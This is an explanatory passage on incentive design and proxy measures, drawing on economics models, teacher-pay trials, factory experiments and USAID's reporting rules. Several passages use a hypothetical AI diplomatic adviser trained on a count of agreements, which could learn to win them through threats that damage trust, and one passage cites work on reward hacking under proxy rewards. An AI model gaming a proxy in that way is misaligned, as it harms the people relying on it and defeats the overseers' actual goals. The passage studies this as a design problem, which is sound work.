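Autor shows that the principal can do better if it can observe effort, by paying one rate for the result that the agent's hours would produce on average and a different rate for the gap between the actual result and that average. In the example, the best rates are 1 and −1. For an extra hour, the agent then earns 7.5 − (*p* − 7.5), or 15 − *p*, which equals *v* in both situations. A designer might record how much negotiating time an adviser's recommendations take, but to set the second rate, the designer would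 also have to know that quick signatures tend to be worth less.

### Gaming without forgery

In Baker's model, gaming means responding to changes in *p* that have no counterpart in *v*. The agent only has to notice when the measure is easy to raise, and doesn't need to forge anything. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) describes how Sears paid mechanics in its car-repair shops based on the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the plan in 1992 as California officials prepared to close its repair business in the state. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) takes another example from the economist Canice Prendergast. The telephone company AT&T once rewarded programmers for the number of lines they wrote, and got programs that were longer than necessary.

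Opportunities like these raise *σ*ₚ without raising the covariance between *p* and *v*, so they lower the best reward rate. The management scholar Steven Kerr made this argument informally in 1975 in "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Gibbons admits that the classic economic model could not represent the problem in Kerr's title, because it treated everything the principal cared about as "output" and assumed that someone could measure it.

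A measure can also stop being informative once people are rewarded for it. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, attribute this point to Baker's later work, which gives the example of a school system that tests its pupils but does not base teachers' pay on the scores. They add that withholding the bonus may not be enough, because ambition can distort the work of employees even on fixed pay. A ministry that tracks an index of agreements without training its AI adviser on it could face a similar problem. If the designer keeps whichever version of the model scores best on the index, the index still influences what the adviser recommends.

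### The angle between the measure and the goal

In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) described performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk, in a model where the agent can take several actions. Gibbons gives a short derivation for two actions and an agent indifferent to risk.

The agent chooses how much of each action to take, *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂). The value to the principal is *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, or *f*·*a* for short, and the measure is *g*·*a*. The vectors *f* and *g* list how much one unit of each action adds to the value and to the measure. Effort costs ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²), or ½|*a*|², where |*a*| is the length of the vector. Doing more of one action therefore doesn't make the other more costly, whereas it can in Holmström and Milgrom's model of an agent with several tasks.

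At a reward rate *b*, the agent takes each action until its marginal cost equals its reward, which gives *a* = *b*·*g*. The surplus is then *b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²|*g*|². It is highest at *b*\* = (*f*·*g*)/|*g*|². Since *f*·*g* equals |*f*||*g*| cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the two vectors, the best rate is

*b*\* = (|*f*|/|*g*|)·cos *θ*

At this rate the surplus is ½|*f*|²·cos² *θ*. If the principal could reward value directly, the agent would choose *a* = *f* and the surplus would be ½|*f*|². Rewarding the measure therefore yields a share cos² *θ* of the best possible surplus. The example of the two governments fits this formula if effort in each situation counts as a separate action. The vectors are then (5, 10) and (10, 5), cos *θ* is 0.8, and the share is 0.64, or 20 out of 31.25.

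Suppose the ministry's adviser can put work into agreements and into trust, with *f* = (3, 4), so a unit of work on trust is worth slightly more. The ministry can measure only agreements, so *g* = (1, 0). A language model doesn't get tired, so the cost here stands for the officials' time and money that its recommendations use. The designer subtracts this cost from the adviser's reward.

| Measure *g* | Reward rate | Work on (agreements, trust) | Value | Cost | Surplus |
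|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value itself, (3, 4) | 1 | (3, 4) | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Agreements, (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Agreements, (1, 0) | 6 | (6, 0) | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Agreements, (1, 0) | 8 | (8, 0) | 24 | 32 | −8 |
| Agreements won by pressure, (1, −0.5) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.4) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Agreements won by pressure, (1, −0.5) | 3 | (3, −1.5) | 3 | 5.6 | −2.6 |

The angle between (3, 4) and (1, 0) is about 53 degrees and its cosine is 0.6, so the ministry can get at most 36% of the ideal surplus by rewarding agreements. No reward rate makes the adviser put effort into building trust. A higher rate only increases its work on agreements, and at twice the best rate the cost of that work equals its value, leaving no surplus. At a rate of 8 the surplus is negative, so the ministry would be better off giving no reward, which in this model means no work and a surplus of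 zero.

In the last two rows, the adviser can win agreements through threats and deadlines that damage trust, so each unit of harm to trust adds half a unit to the measure. The angle is about 80 degrees, and the measure yields only 3% of the ideal surplus. A rate of 3, which was best when agreements and trust were separate, now leaves the ministry worse off than offering no reward. If each unit of harm to trust added three quarters of a unit to the measure, the angle would be exactly 90 degrees and the best rate would be zero.

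The length of *g* matters much less than its direction. If the ministry gave ten points for each agreement, *g* would be (10, 0) and the best rate would fall from 3 to 0.3, but the adviser would do the same work. Gibbons calls the issue of length scaling and the issue of direction alignment. A designer can correct bad scaling by adjusting *b*, but this does not bring the direction of *g* any closer to that of *f*.

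The angle between the proxy and the true reward also matters in machine learning. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents the policies a system could adopt as points in a bounded region. Training on a proxy reward moves the policy through this region until it reaches the border and has to change direction. Past a critical angle, further training then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. This outcome is worse than the one under the ministry's first measure, where the value kept rising (9, then 18, then 24) and the loss came from the cost. The paper also finds that more optimisation pressure makes the reversal more likely, which is one argument for training less hard on a proxy.

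### More data reduces noise but not distortion

None of these calculations included noise. Kaarbøe and Olsen give the best rate for an agent who dislikes risk, when the measure also contains random variation with variance *σ*²:

*b*\* = |*f*||*g*| cos *θ* / (|*g*|² + *r*·*σ*²)

As in Holmström and Milgrom's formula, noise affects the rate only when *r*, the agent's dislike of risk, is above zero. The angle affects the rate whatever *r* is.

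If a human adviser with *r* = 1 is rewarded for agreements, as in the first example, and the count of agreements has a variance of 2, the best rate falls from 3 to 1 and the surplus from 4.5 to 1.5. If the ministry could average a hundred independent readings of the same work, the variance would drop to 0.02 and the surplus would recover to about 4.4. More readings would bring the surplus closer to 4.5, but never to 12.5, because every reading leaves out trust. For an AI adviser, whose *r* is presumably near zero, the surplus is about 4.5 from the start. Noise may slow its training, and more examples can help with that, but they would only make it better at winning agreements.

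This is also why a high correlation between a measure and the goal is weak evidence that the measure is safe to reward. Gibbons, following Baker, compares a division's accounting earnings with the firm's stock price. The business cycle moves them up and down together, so they may be highly correlated. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager paid on them has reason to ignore the long run. Similarly, a regional boom could raise both trade agreements and trust for several years, whatever the adviser recommended. Conversely, a measure with *g* = (3, 4) and enormous random variation would hardly correlate with value, but an agent indifferent to risk would still produce the full 12.5. Gibbons concludes that "alignment is more important than noise". To find the angle, a designer has to learn how changes in the adviser's actions affect the measure and the goal, and historical records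 may not contain that information.

The angle is a less reliable guide when some actions cost more than others. Suppose that work on trust costs four times as much as work on agreements. The ideal is then (3, 1), with a surplus of 6.5. Rewarding agreements still yields 4.5, which is now 69% of the ideal surplus instead of 36%, because neglecting trust does less damage when trust costs more to build. The angle is the same in both cases, since *f* and *g* have not changed.

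Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, proves a stronger result for agents who dislike risk. He compares measures that are equally noisy relative to the agent's influence on them. The one that points in exactly the same direction as the principal's value is best only if all tasks are equally difficult and don't affect one another. Otherwise, the best measure can be almost at right angles to the value, because a noisy reward is better concentrated on easier tasks. For an agent indifferent to risk, a perfectly aligned measure remains ideal however difficult the tasks are.

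### Adding a second measure

A combination of measures might point in the right direction even if no single measure does. Thiele cites a 1994 paper by the accounting scholars Feltham and Xie as an analysis of how a principal can combine several measures to reduce both distortion and risk.

Suppose the ministry also counts agreements still in force after five years. Survival depends on careful drafting and on trust, so let this second measure be (2, 1). Rewarding this measure alone at a rate of 2 leads the adviser to do (4, 2) units of work and yields a surplus of 10, or 80% of the ideal. Combining the two measures yields the full 12.5. The ministry adds 4 for each unit of survival and deducts 5 for each signature, so the combined reward is 4 × (2, 1) − 5 × (1, 0) = (3, 4).

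The deduction makes sense even though the ministry wants agreements, because survival already gives too much weight to work on them and the deduction removes the excess. Large rates of opposite sign would be expensive with a risk-averse human adviser, because they expose pay to the noise in both measures. They also require the designer to know both vectors well.

Adding measures doesn't always help. With two actions, the ministry needs at least one measure that responds to work on trust. If it added counts of ratified treaties, cleared payments and troop withdrawals, and work on trust affected none of them, every measure would have a zero in the second place, and so would every combination of them. The adviser would still have no reason to work on trust. In practice, trust probably has some effect on most of these results, so the designer can use them to reward work on trust, though a weak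 effect requires large offsetting rates like the ones above.

New measures also cost money. Thiele compares a principal who invests in them directly with one who hires a supervisor to collect them. Hiring a supervisor creates another incentive problem, because the principal can't observe how hard the supervisor works. It is more likely to be worthwhile when the free measure is badly distorted, as long as the supervisor's evaluations are precise enough. Even a successful new measure can lead people to neglect another task if the two tasks compete for their effort. Thiele describes how the University of Rochester's business school changed its evaluation and rewards in the early 1990s to improve teaching. Teaching got significantly better, but research output declined.

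In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) study what a firm should do when it has a measure for each goal but one of the measures is poor. In their model, a manager divides a fixed resource between two goals and, as in Baker's 1992 model, knows beforehand how each division will affect the measures. The firm does best to set a high reward rate on the good measure and a low one on the poor measure, which leads the manager to favour the well-measured goal. Raising the low rate to correct this would encourage more gaming of the poor measure.

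Chaigneau and Sahuguet's solution is to hire a manager who cares more about the poorly measured goal than the firm does. The firm can then reward the well-measured goal even more strongly and the other less, relying on the manager's own preference to prevent neglect. They use this to explain why companies committed to environmental and social goals often pay executives very little for meeting them, a practice critics have called window dressing. Such a company may be relying on a chief executive who already cares about those goals. Hiring this kind of manager has no advantage if the manager has no private information, or if the measures are all perfect or all useless. The ministry's designer could try something similar by starting with a model that favours trust more than the ministry does, but this would work only if training on agreements didn't remove that preference.

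## Teachers paid for test scores

Teachers were Holmström and Milgrom's leading example, and economists have since tested the effects of paying teachers for test scores. In the best of these trials, schools are chosen by lottery to offer a bonus, and the researchers also measure outcomes that earn no bonus, which are the ones likely to suffer under the theory. These outcomes mostly held steady in Kenya, rose in India and fell in Pakistan.

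### Kenya: more exam practice, no better attendance

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied a programme that a Dutch charity ran in western Kenya in 1998 and 1999. A lottery picked 50 of 100 schools with below-average results to take part. If a school's pupils in grades 4 to 8 did well in the government's district exams, the teachers of those grades won prizes. These ranged from bed linen worth about $26 to a suit worth about $51, or 21% to 43% of a typical monthly salary. Teachers at 24 of the 50 schools won prizes.

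The charity tried to stop teachers from raising scores by keeping weak pupils away from the exam. Its formula counted every pupil enrolled at the start. Absent pupils received 15 out of 100 in most subjects, less than the 25 they would probably have got by guessing, and zero in the English essay.

The table gives the difference between prize schools and comparison schools. Scores are in standard deviations, where a gain of 0.1 moves an average pupil to the 54th percentile. The other rows are in percentage points.

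| Outcome | 1998 | 1999 | 2000, after the prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.03 |
| District exam, pupils who sat it | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Charity's own exam, no prizes | +0.05 | −0.02 | – |
| Pupils sitting the district exam | +6.4 | +7.0 | −0.5 |
| Pupils dropping out | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Teachers present at school | −1.4 | +0.2 | – |
| Pupils given homework | −4.5 | −0.8 | – |
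| Exam-practice sessions held | +4.2 | +7.4 | – |

The 1999 rises in the formula score, exam participation and practice sessions are hard to explain by chance. The evidence for the district exam is weaker, and the remaining differences could all be due to chance.

Most of the rise in the formula score came from more pupils sitting the exams. In 1999 a pupil who sat the exams averaged 38 points per subject, and an absent one counted for about 13. Getting seven more pupils in every hundred to sit therefore added about 1.8 points to a school's average (0.07 × 25). The 59% of pupils who sat the exams also scored about 1.7 points higher, which added only about 1 point (0.59 × 1.7). The formula penalised dropping out too, since dropouts missed the exams, but keeping a child in school all year is presumably harder than persuading one to turn up on exam day.

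Some of the improvement in scores probably came from exam technique. Kenyan teachers tell pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question unanswered, and the district exams were almost entirely multiple choice. The charity's 1999 exam mostly asked pupils to fill in blanks. On its harder English questions, pupils in prize schools did 3.6 percentage points better than other pupils on multiple-choice questions and 2.2 points better on fill-in questions, though the 2.2-point difference could be chance.

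Three-quarters of the teachers said they had set more homework because of the programme, but their pupils reported no increase. About one teacher in five was absent on a given day, and the prizes didn't change that.

Glewwe and colleagues caution that their estimate for the charity's 1999 exam is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.14 to a gain of about 0.11, and that the gap between the two exams could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the gains lasted after the prizes stopped. So many pupils had left the sample by 2000 that the data are consistent with pupils keeping all of the gains or none of them. Other programmes in the same area did produce lasting gains, which makes the fading look suspicious. But the economists who ran the Indian trial reply that the effects of almost all education programmes seem to decay once they end, so fading is weak evidence that the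 original gains weren't real learning.

### India: gains in subjects that earned no bonus

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a larger trial that began in the state of Andhra Pradesh in 2005. In 100 government primary schools, teachers earned a bonus based on their own pupils' progress in maths and Telugu, the local language. In another 100, all teachers in a school received the same bonus, based on the whole school's progress, and in a further 100 there was no bonus. In the first year, the bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of average improvement beyond the first five, so a ten-point improvement paid 2,500 rupees. A regular teacher earned around 8,000 rupees a month at the time.

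After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in Telugu. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, although teachers earned no bonus for those subjects. The same teacher usually taught a class every subject, so teachers could easily have dropped science to do more maths. In the first year, schools heard about the science and social studies tests only a week beforehand, and pupils were already ahead by 0.11 and 0.14, so the teachers weren't just teaching those subjects to impress the researchers.

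To find out where these gains came from, Muralidharan and Sundararaman calculated how far each pupil's maths and Telugu scores exceeded what earlier results and background predicted. Once they allowed for this extra progress, attending a bonus school made almost no further difference in the other two subjects. Pupils probably learned more science because they read and calculated better, not because the schools taught it better. In second-year science the remaining difference was slightly negative, at −0.05. That could be chance, or the schools could have neglected science slightly, with pupils' better reading more than making up for it.

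As in Kenya, attendance didn't improve and classroom observers saw no change in teaching, though the teachers themselves described one. In bonus schools, 42% of teachers mentioned extra homework, against 20% elsewhere, and 16% mentioned classes outside school hours, against 5%. The Kenyan experience gives some reason to doubt the homework claim, and the homework teachers reported had no clear relation to pupils' progress. The extra classes are more believable, since pupils whose teachers reported them made more progress.

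### Pakistan: higher scores and less love of learning

Neither trial measured whether pupils still liked learning, though opponents of test-based pay had worried about something close to that. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity* (Brown and Andrabi, 2022) measured pupils' liking for learning in 234 private schools in Pakistan. For 2018, teachers in one group of schools got a flat 5% raise. In a second group, raises ranged from 0 to 10% depending on how much the teachers' pupils improved on tests. In a third, raises had the same range but depended on a manager's rating.

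Pay based on test scores and pay based on managers' ratings both raised test scores by 0.09 standard deviations, and rote-memory questions didn't account for the gain. But pay for test scores lowered pupils' socio-emotional development, which the researchers measured with questionnaires about traits such as curiosity and ethical behaviour. Pupils' love of learning fell, and more of them wanted to change schools. Video of the lessons suggests that this was because teachers spent five times as long on test preparation and lectured, yelled and punished more. Pay based on managers' ratings slightly improved socio-emotional development.

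The managers' judgement helped because most of them valued more than test scores. Before the trial, they had set goals for each teacher. Within the manager-rated group, goals that focused more on test scores led to higher scores and worse socio-emotional development, just as the test-based raise did. Ratings by the worst fifth of managers had no detectable effect on pupils. Managers can also overlook things. In *Power to the Personnel?*, a trial of employee awards, Kala and McKelway (2026) found that workers discussed their work with each other less when managers picked the winners.

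### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

A teacher can improve maths and science together, but a worker packing goods has to trade speed against care. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied 126 workers at five firms in Fujian province who did simple jobs such as packing alarms and fitting parts into clocks. The firms counted each worker's output, but they checked at most 5% of the items for quality and didn't record who had made them.

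The researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every item and traced each defect to the worker who made it. After a baseline round, each worker did two more. In one, which typically lasted a day, workers earned a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The bonus came to roughly 40% of ordinary pay. In the other, they received only a letter encouraging hard work. Half the workers did the bonus round first.

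Hourly output rose 26% above the baseline with the bonus and 9% with the letter. Workers made 0.9% of all possible mistakes in the baseline round, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. After allowing for differences between workers, Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72% compared with the letter. Since defects were rare to begin with, the firms still got more good output.

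The decline in quality came from workers whose normal pay was a flat hourly wage. Compared with the letter, the bonus raised their output by 29% and their defect rate by 97%. Workers who already earned a piece rate, a payment for each item, produced only about 4% more, with no clear change in defects. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) reached the same conclusion in the published version of the paper. The piece-rate workers probably produced little more because they were already close to their top speed. If so, they may also have become less careful long before the inspectors came, but we can't tell by comparing the two groups' defect rates, because the groups did different jobs.

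Secrecy seems to have mattered, because a similar bonus in an earlier experiment at one of the same factories did no detectable harm to quality on tasks where managers could see it. Hong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an economics journal paid its referees to report on time. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

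### Why unrewarded outcomes fell, held or rose

The factory result is an example of effort substitution, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model of an agent with several tasks. The Kenyan result is milder. Attendance and homework were poor before the prizes and stayed poor, so the teachers didn't take effort away from them. Exam practice in Kenya typically happens in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, so it added to the teachers' work. This is closer to Baker's model of a distorted measure, where the agent never starts on the unrewarded work. Glewwe and colleagues point out that they found none of the harm that competing tasks would cause.

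In India, nothing suggests that teaching maths made science less tiring to teach, so the tasks probably didn't help each other in Holmström and Milgrom's sense. The benefit came through the pupils, because an hour spent on reading also improved their science. In Baker's terms, the measure was therefore more closely aligned with the goal than its name suggests.

The design of the tests probably widened the gap between Kenya and India. At most 43% of the questions on an Indian test were multiple choice, and about 30% asked for a familiar skill in an unfamiliar form. Pupils in the bonus schools gained about as much on these unfamiliar questions as on textbook-style ones, so teachers had little to gain from drilling a format. But a broad test protects only what it covers. In Pakistan, the score gains didn't come from rote memory either, and pupils' love of learning still fell.

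Whether a bonus helps pupils also depends on how hard teachers work without one. Muralidharan and Sundararaman borrow this argument from the economist Derek Neal. Suppose an hour of good teaching is worth 10 to pupils, an hour of exam drill is worth 6, and a bonus moves teachers entirely to drill. If a diligent teacher goes from six hours of good teaching to seven of drill, the total value to pupils falls from 60 to 42. The same switch raises the total from 20 to 30 if a teacher who used to do two hours now does five.

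Surveyors found a quarter of Indian teachers absent on any given day, so teachers had plenty of idle time to draw on. J-PAL's *The Effects of Performance Pay among Private School Teachers in Pakistan* reports attendance of nearly 90%, which fits the harm found there. Idle time can't explain why Kenya did worse than India, since absence was almost as common in the Kenyan schools. Part of the reason may be that Kenyan teachers could win prizes only as a school. In India, individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 after two years, compared with 0.15 for school-wide bonuses.

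### What to expect from other agents

An agent under a new reward tends to look for the easiest way to raise the measure, and the effect on its other goals depends on the time and resources this takes. In *Hierarchy and Performance Pay*, a trial across 131 sub-districts of Pakistan's Punjab province, agricultural advisers whose pay depended on digitally logged activity responded mainly by visiting the same farmers more often. The repeat visits did no obvious damage, but they did little for farmers who had never been visited.

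Rewarding a measurable task can also improve unmeasured tasks that use the same skill. An adviser rewarded for treaties may have to learn which ministers in a neighbouring country can deliver what they promise, and that knowledge also helps in choosing a secret envoy. Harm is more likely when a single decision affects both goals, as when a deadline gets a treaty signed but loses some goodwill, and nobody can trace that loss to the advice.

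To find out which of these is happening, one has to measure something that earns no reward, preferably without warning. If the ministry's designer adds a reward for treaties to a model already trained hard towards countable results, and finds no further decline in its attention to trust, most of the decline may already have happened, as with the piece-rate workers. It is better to compare the model with what it was before any such training.

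## Foreign aid agencies that must report measurable results

Aid agencies often pursue goals that are harder to test than pupils' knowledge of subjects that earned their teachers no bonus. They try to build institutions, such as a health ministry that can run its own clinics, and to gain the trust of the officials whose cooperation they need. *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (Natsios, 2010) points out that the aid has to end before anyone can tell whether such an institution will last. Andrew Natsios headed the US Agency for International Development (USAID) from 2001 until the start of 2006, and he came to believe that reporting rules were driving the agency away from this work.

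### How a reporting rule reaches a field office

In 1993 Congress passed the Government Performance and Results Act, which required federal agencies to set goals and report progress in an "objective, quantifiable, and measurable form". Agencies file these reports every quarter, according to the Scholars Strategy Network.

USAID applied the law more strictly than most agencies. In the mid-1990s the State Department was trying to absorb USAID, whose head, Brian Atwood, hoped to prove the agency's worth with good numbers. Headquarters made every country office report each year on a set of indicators, and each indicator had to be able to show change from one year to the next. Such a rule excludes much institution-building, because a ministry may take a decade to improve. By 2010 the State Department's list of standard indicators for aid had grown from 400 to 1,100.

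Auditors and budget officials added to the pressure. Atwood recalled that USAID's inspector general wanted goals that staff could measure every six months, and used the results to shut down programmes that needed five to ten years. A bad audit could end an officer's career. The White House budget office scored programmes to link their funding to results, although Natsios thinks politics still decided most budgets. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, officials asked every month about USAID's "burn rate", the speed at which it was spending its money. Consulting Afghans about a project slows spending, so officers had a reason to work through large contractors and charities instead.

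One former mission director estimated that budgets and reports dominated staff time for almost eight months of every year. An agency faced stiff penalties for breaking the rules, but none if its staff stopped meeting local officials. Reports and meetings draw on the same working hours, so Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts effort substitution, in which staff spend more time on reports and less on meetings.

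### Delivering medicines or building a ministry

Natsios claims that the more an aid programme transforms a country, the harder it is to measure precisely. When an agency delivers vaccines or food, it can count the results and largely controls them. Building institutions and persuading governments to reform take longer, and both depend on local leaders who may not cooperate. An American-funded charity can vaccinate a district's children and report the number. If USAID instead funds, trains and equips the health ministry to do it, the campaign may go worse that year, but the ministry may still be vaccinating children after the Americans leave.

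Natsios's main example is PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV/AIDS that began in 2003. It counted each person who came to a clinic for antiretroviral drugs, which overstated the number in treatment because many never returned. It also worked mostly through contractors and charities, bypassing health ministries. In its first five years it spent little on institutions anywhere except South Africa, whose government refused American-funded drugs and asked for training instead. Natsios calls PEPFAR a great success as disaster relief. But patients need the drugs for life, and he feared that the programme would collapse if Congress cut its budget, because no local institution could take over. He nevertheless copied its design for a malaria programme in 2005, because Congress and outside advocates wanted aid of that kind.

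In Afghanistan, the Defense Department wanted to judge the education programme by the number of school buildings. USAID's officers preferred to count the children in school, the share who were girls, the textbooks, and the trained teachers who turned up for work. The US military built schools quickly without deciding who would teach in them, and the education ministry often didn't staff them. USAID's counts were less distorted in the sense of Baker's model, but they still didn't measure whether children were learning or whether the ministry could carry on without outside help.

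Spending moved in the direction the argument predicts. Health's share of the American aid budget rose from about 6% in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. The rule of law and good governance received 8% in 2009, or 4% excluding Afghanistan and Iraq. But Natsios also gives other reasons for this pattern. Nobody lobbies in favour of disease, whereas governance reform threatens powerful people in poor countries, and American farm groups oppose agricultural aid. The figures don't show how much of the pattern is due to measurability and how much to these other causes.

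The claim is also too strong, because people did eventually measure some of the transformative work he describes. USAID helped to build a network of clinics in Afghanistan. Its staff expected the clinics to show no results for six or seven years, and by 2008 the death rate of children under five had fallen by 26%. A study of USAID's democracy programmes from 1985 to 2005 found that they had made countries more democratic, though some of the effect took several years to appear. The obstacle in these cases was the annual reporting schedule, and a more patient overseer could have rewarded the work.

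Natsios bases his argument on his own career and says he found no research on how compliance rules affect aid. Other officers share his view, and the Foreign Service Journal's *A Clash of Bureaucracies* (2021) says that staff quickly learn the same lesson in the field. But aid officers would gain from lighter oversight, so their agreement doesn't prove him right.

### Nine agencies and 9,312 projects

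Dan Honig, who studies public organisations, looked for broader evidence in his book *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) and a related article, *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2018). Navigation by judgement is his term for letting field staff decide what to do, instead of steering them with targets and controls. The book's database covers more than 14,000 projects from nine agencies. The article analyses 9,312 of them, from 1994 to 2013, because the index he uses to measure unpredictability begins only in 1994.

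Each project has a success rating from 1 to 6, based on the project's relevance, effectiveness, efficiency, sustainability and impact. Project staff, the agency's evaluation department or an outside evaluator gave the rating. Unpredictability, *F*, is measured by a country's score on the State Fragility Index, which runs from 0 to 25.

An agency's autonomy, *A*, is the average of five indicators from surveys of aid practice between 2005 and 2010, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of them reflect its freedom from politicians at home. They measure the share of its aid that recipients can spend outside the donor country and how closely its payments match its forecasts. The other three reflect its willingness to give up control, for example by using the recipient government's accounting system. As a check, Honig asked 28 aid experts how much each agency's field offices could decide, and their answers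 agreed fairly well with the scores (a correlation of 0.73).

His simplest estimate is

rating = the agency's own baseline − 0.170·*F* + 0.205·*F*·*A*

Each extra point of fragility therefore changes the rating by −0.170 + 0.205·*A*. This is about −0.055 for the European Commission, the least autonomous agency in the data (*A* = 0.56), and about −0.006 for Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), the most autonomous (*A* = 0.80). Moving from a country like Armenia to one like Nigeria adds ten points of fragility, which would lower the Commission's rating by about half a point and DFID's by almost nothing.

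Honig attributes the difference to *soft information*, which a skilled observer can use but can't prove to headquarters. For instance, a field officer may sense that a minister is about to lose his job and start working with career civil servants instead. Such knowledge is more useful in an unpredictable country, where plans made at headquarters go out of date sooner. Staff who can't act on soft information also have no reason to gather it. Baker's model leaves out this effect because its agent learns the circumstances without effort.

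The agencies rate their own projects, so the results could reflect inflated ratings. An agency that overrates all its projects equally wouldn't bias the estimate, which compares each agency only with itself. The estimate would be misleading if DFID's staff used their freedom to overrate projects in chaotic countries in particular. Honig's result barely changed when he controlled for who had done the rating. He also rated about a dozen World Bank projects from their files without knowing the Bank's ratings, and his ratings never differed from the Bank's by more than one point. This suggests that the World Bank's ratings are reliable, but it doesn't test DFID's.

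The small number of agencies is a more serious weakness. Eight of the nine have autonomy scores between 0.56 and 0.68, and DFID's score is far higher. When Honig estimates the effect of fragility for each agency separately, DFID's ratings hardly fall as fragility rises. Among the other eight, however, the size of the fall has almost no relation to autonomy (a simple correlation of about 0.1, where his argument predicts a clearly negative one). The pooled estimate uses much more information than this, and he reports that it holds up when he checks for outliers. But some other difference between DFID and the rest could account for much of the pattern.

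The autonomy score also doesn't measure the use of indicators or targets, so these statistics can't show that measurement caused the harm. The data include none of the ten least autonomous agencies. USAID is one of those ten, with a score of 0.36 that ranks it 30th of the 33 agencies Honig could score. But Natsios calls USAID before 2005 by far the most decentralised aid agency, citing a study of how much authority its field managers had. Both could be right, since a field manager can be free to choose a contractor and still have to report numbers to Congress.

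The book predicts that judgement should help more when a task is hard to verify. The International Growth Centre's *Choices, choices* quotes the book's definition of verifiability, which is how tightly a project's goals are linked to the best number available. By this definition, a task can produce a result that is easy to check and still be hard to verify. For example, anyone can count the people in a training session, but the count may be only loosely connected to better government.

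Honig's earlier paper, also titled *Navigation by Judgment* (2014), compared different types of task. Autonomy made no clear difference to projects that built something or delivered a service that was easy to monitor. In 1,530 projects concerned with administration and policy, the ratings of more autonomous agencies again fell less as fragility rose. Some of the narrower comparisons include too few projects to trust. For 39 projects in transport management, the estimates imply that the ratings of an agency like DFID would rise by more than three points as fragility rose by ten, which is hard to believe on a six-point scale. The official categories are also crude, grouping the delivery of HIV drugs with awareness campaigns.

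### Two projects for South African municipalities

Honig's case studies, which compare USAID with DFID in Liberia and South Africa, show the link between measurement and failure more clearly. In the mid-2000s both agencies hired contractors to help South African municipalities improve their services and finances, including billing and debt management.

Under USAID's project, a trainer arrived on an agreed day, taught a session on a topic such as debt management, and recorded how many people attended. DFID's advisers lived in the municipalities for two or three years. They assessed each one's needs, set their own goals and reported on them in writing, without relying on numbers that an outsider could check.

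USAID's project met its targets. The sessions took place and people came, but staff told Honig that little changed, and one described the measure as counting "bums on seats". A team member recalled having no authority over the municipal employees, who sometimes said they had other priorities. Honig writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that one long-serving manager whose municipality had received USAID's help didn't remember USAID. DFID's advisers didn't succeed everywhere, but they often found a way to improve how a municipality worked. Officials and project staff described some real changes, and the South African government used the project as a model for its own. Visiting trainers have little chance to earn the kind of cooperation DFID's advisers got, since people involved said the advisers' constant presence had kept the municipalities from sidelining them.

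The projects differed in method as well as in reporting, so resident advisers might have done better even if DFID had counted their meetings. But Honig found that USAID had considered resident advisers and at first rejected them, partly because their work would have been hard to measure consistently. The need for numbers affected the choice of project before work began. An AI adviser rewarded for countable results could introduce the same bias just by recommending one design over another. USAID eventually placed some advisers in municipalities and had them report on meetings held and guidelines drafted.

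This evidence comes from interviews after the event, and people who worked on a disappointing project have a reason to blame its targets. On the other hand, South Africa was a fairly predictable country, where, according to Honig's theory, judgement should help least.

A case from Liberia is closer to Natsios's example of the health ministry. In 2006 the country's health minister asked USAID to help set up an office of financial management. USAID declined, though it offered support after the American ambassador intervened. DFID agreed to help. Its staff soon realised that the wrong people were running the office and had them replaced before there was any performance data. Honig reports that the office was thriving by 2014.

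### The case for paying for results

Honig acknowledges that relying on field staff's judgement also has risks, since staff with more freedom can use it for private gain, fall under the influence of local interests, act on prejudice, or be wrong. Natsios would keep audits that trace money, investigations of theft and checks on accounting systems. He objects mainly to letting auditors decide whether a development programme works.

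One of his own examples shows why institution-building also needs outside checks. USAID had built up services in Asia that sent advisers to farmers. When evaluators asked hundreds of farmers whether these services were useful, a large majority said no, and USAID phased them out.

Supporters of results-based aid think agencies too rarely pay for outcomes, such as the share of children vaccinated, and want them to do so instead of paying for staff and vehicles. Honig mentions the World Bank's performance-based financing and the Center for Global Development's proposal for "Cash on Delivery". If a government is paid only for vaccinated children, and someone independent counts them, it gains nothing by billing for nurses who never turn up. It can also choose its own methods, so paying for outcomes need not involve the detailed controls that Natsios describes.

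In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Honig strongly supports payment for performance on tasks such as building a road or delivering a vaccine, where an agency can measure the result it actually wants. He also thinks measures can help staff learn when no reward depends on them. The number of people trained in South Africa could have been useful to USAID's managers if they had not been under pressure to reach a target. In an interview with Gainer, he suggests that agencies that prefer tight control could take on verifiable work in stable countries and leave the rest to agencies that already rely on judgement. This resembles Holmström and Milgrom's advice to give measurable tasks to one agent and hard-to-measure tasks to another.

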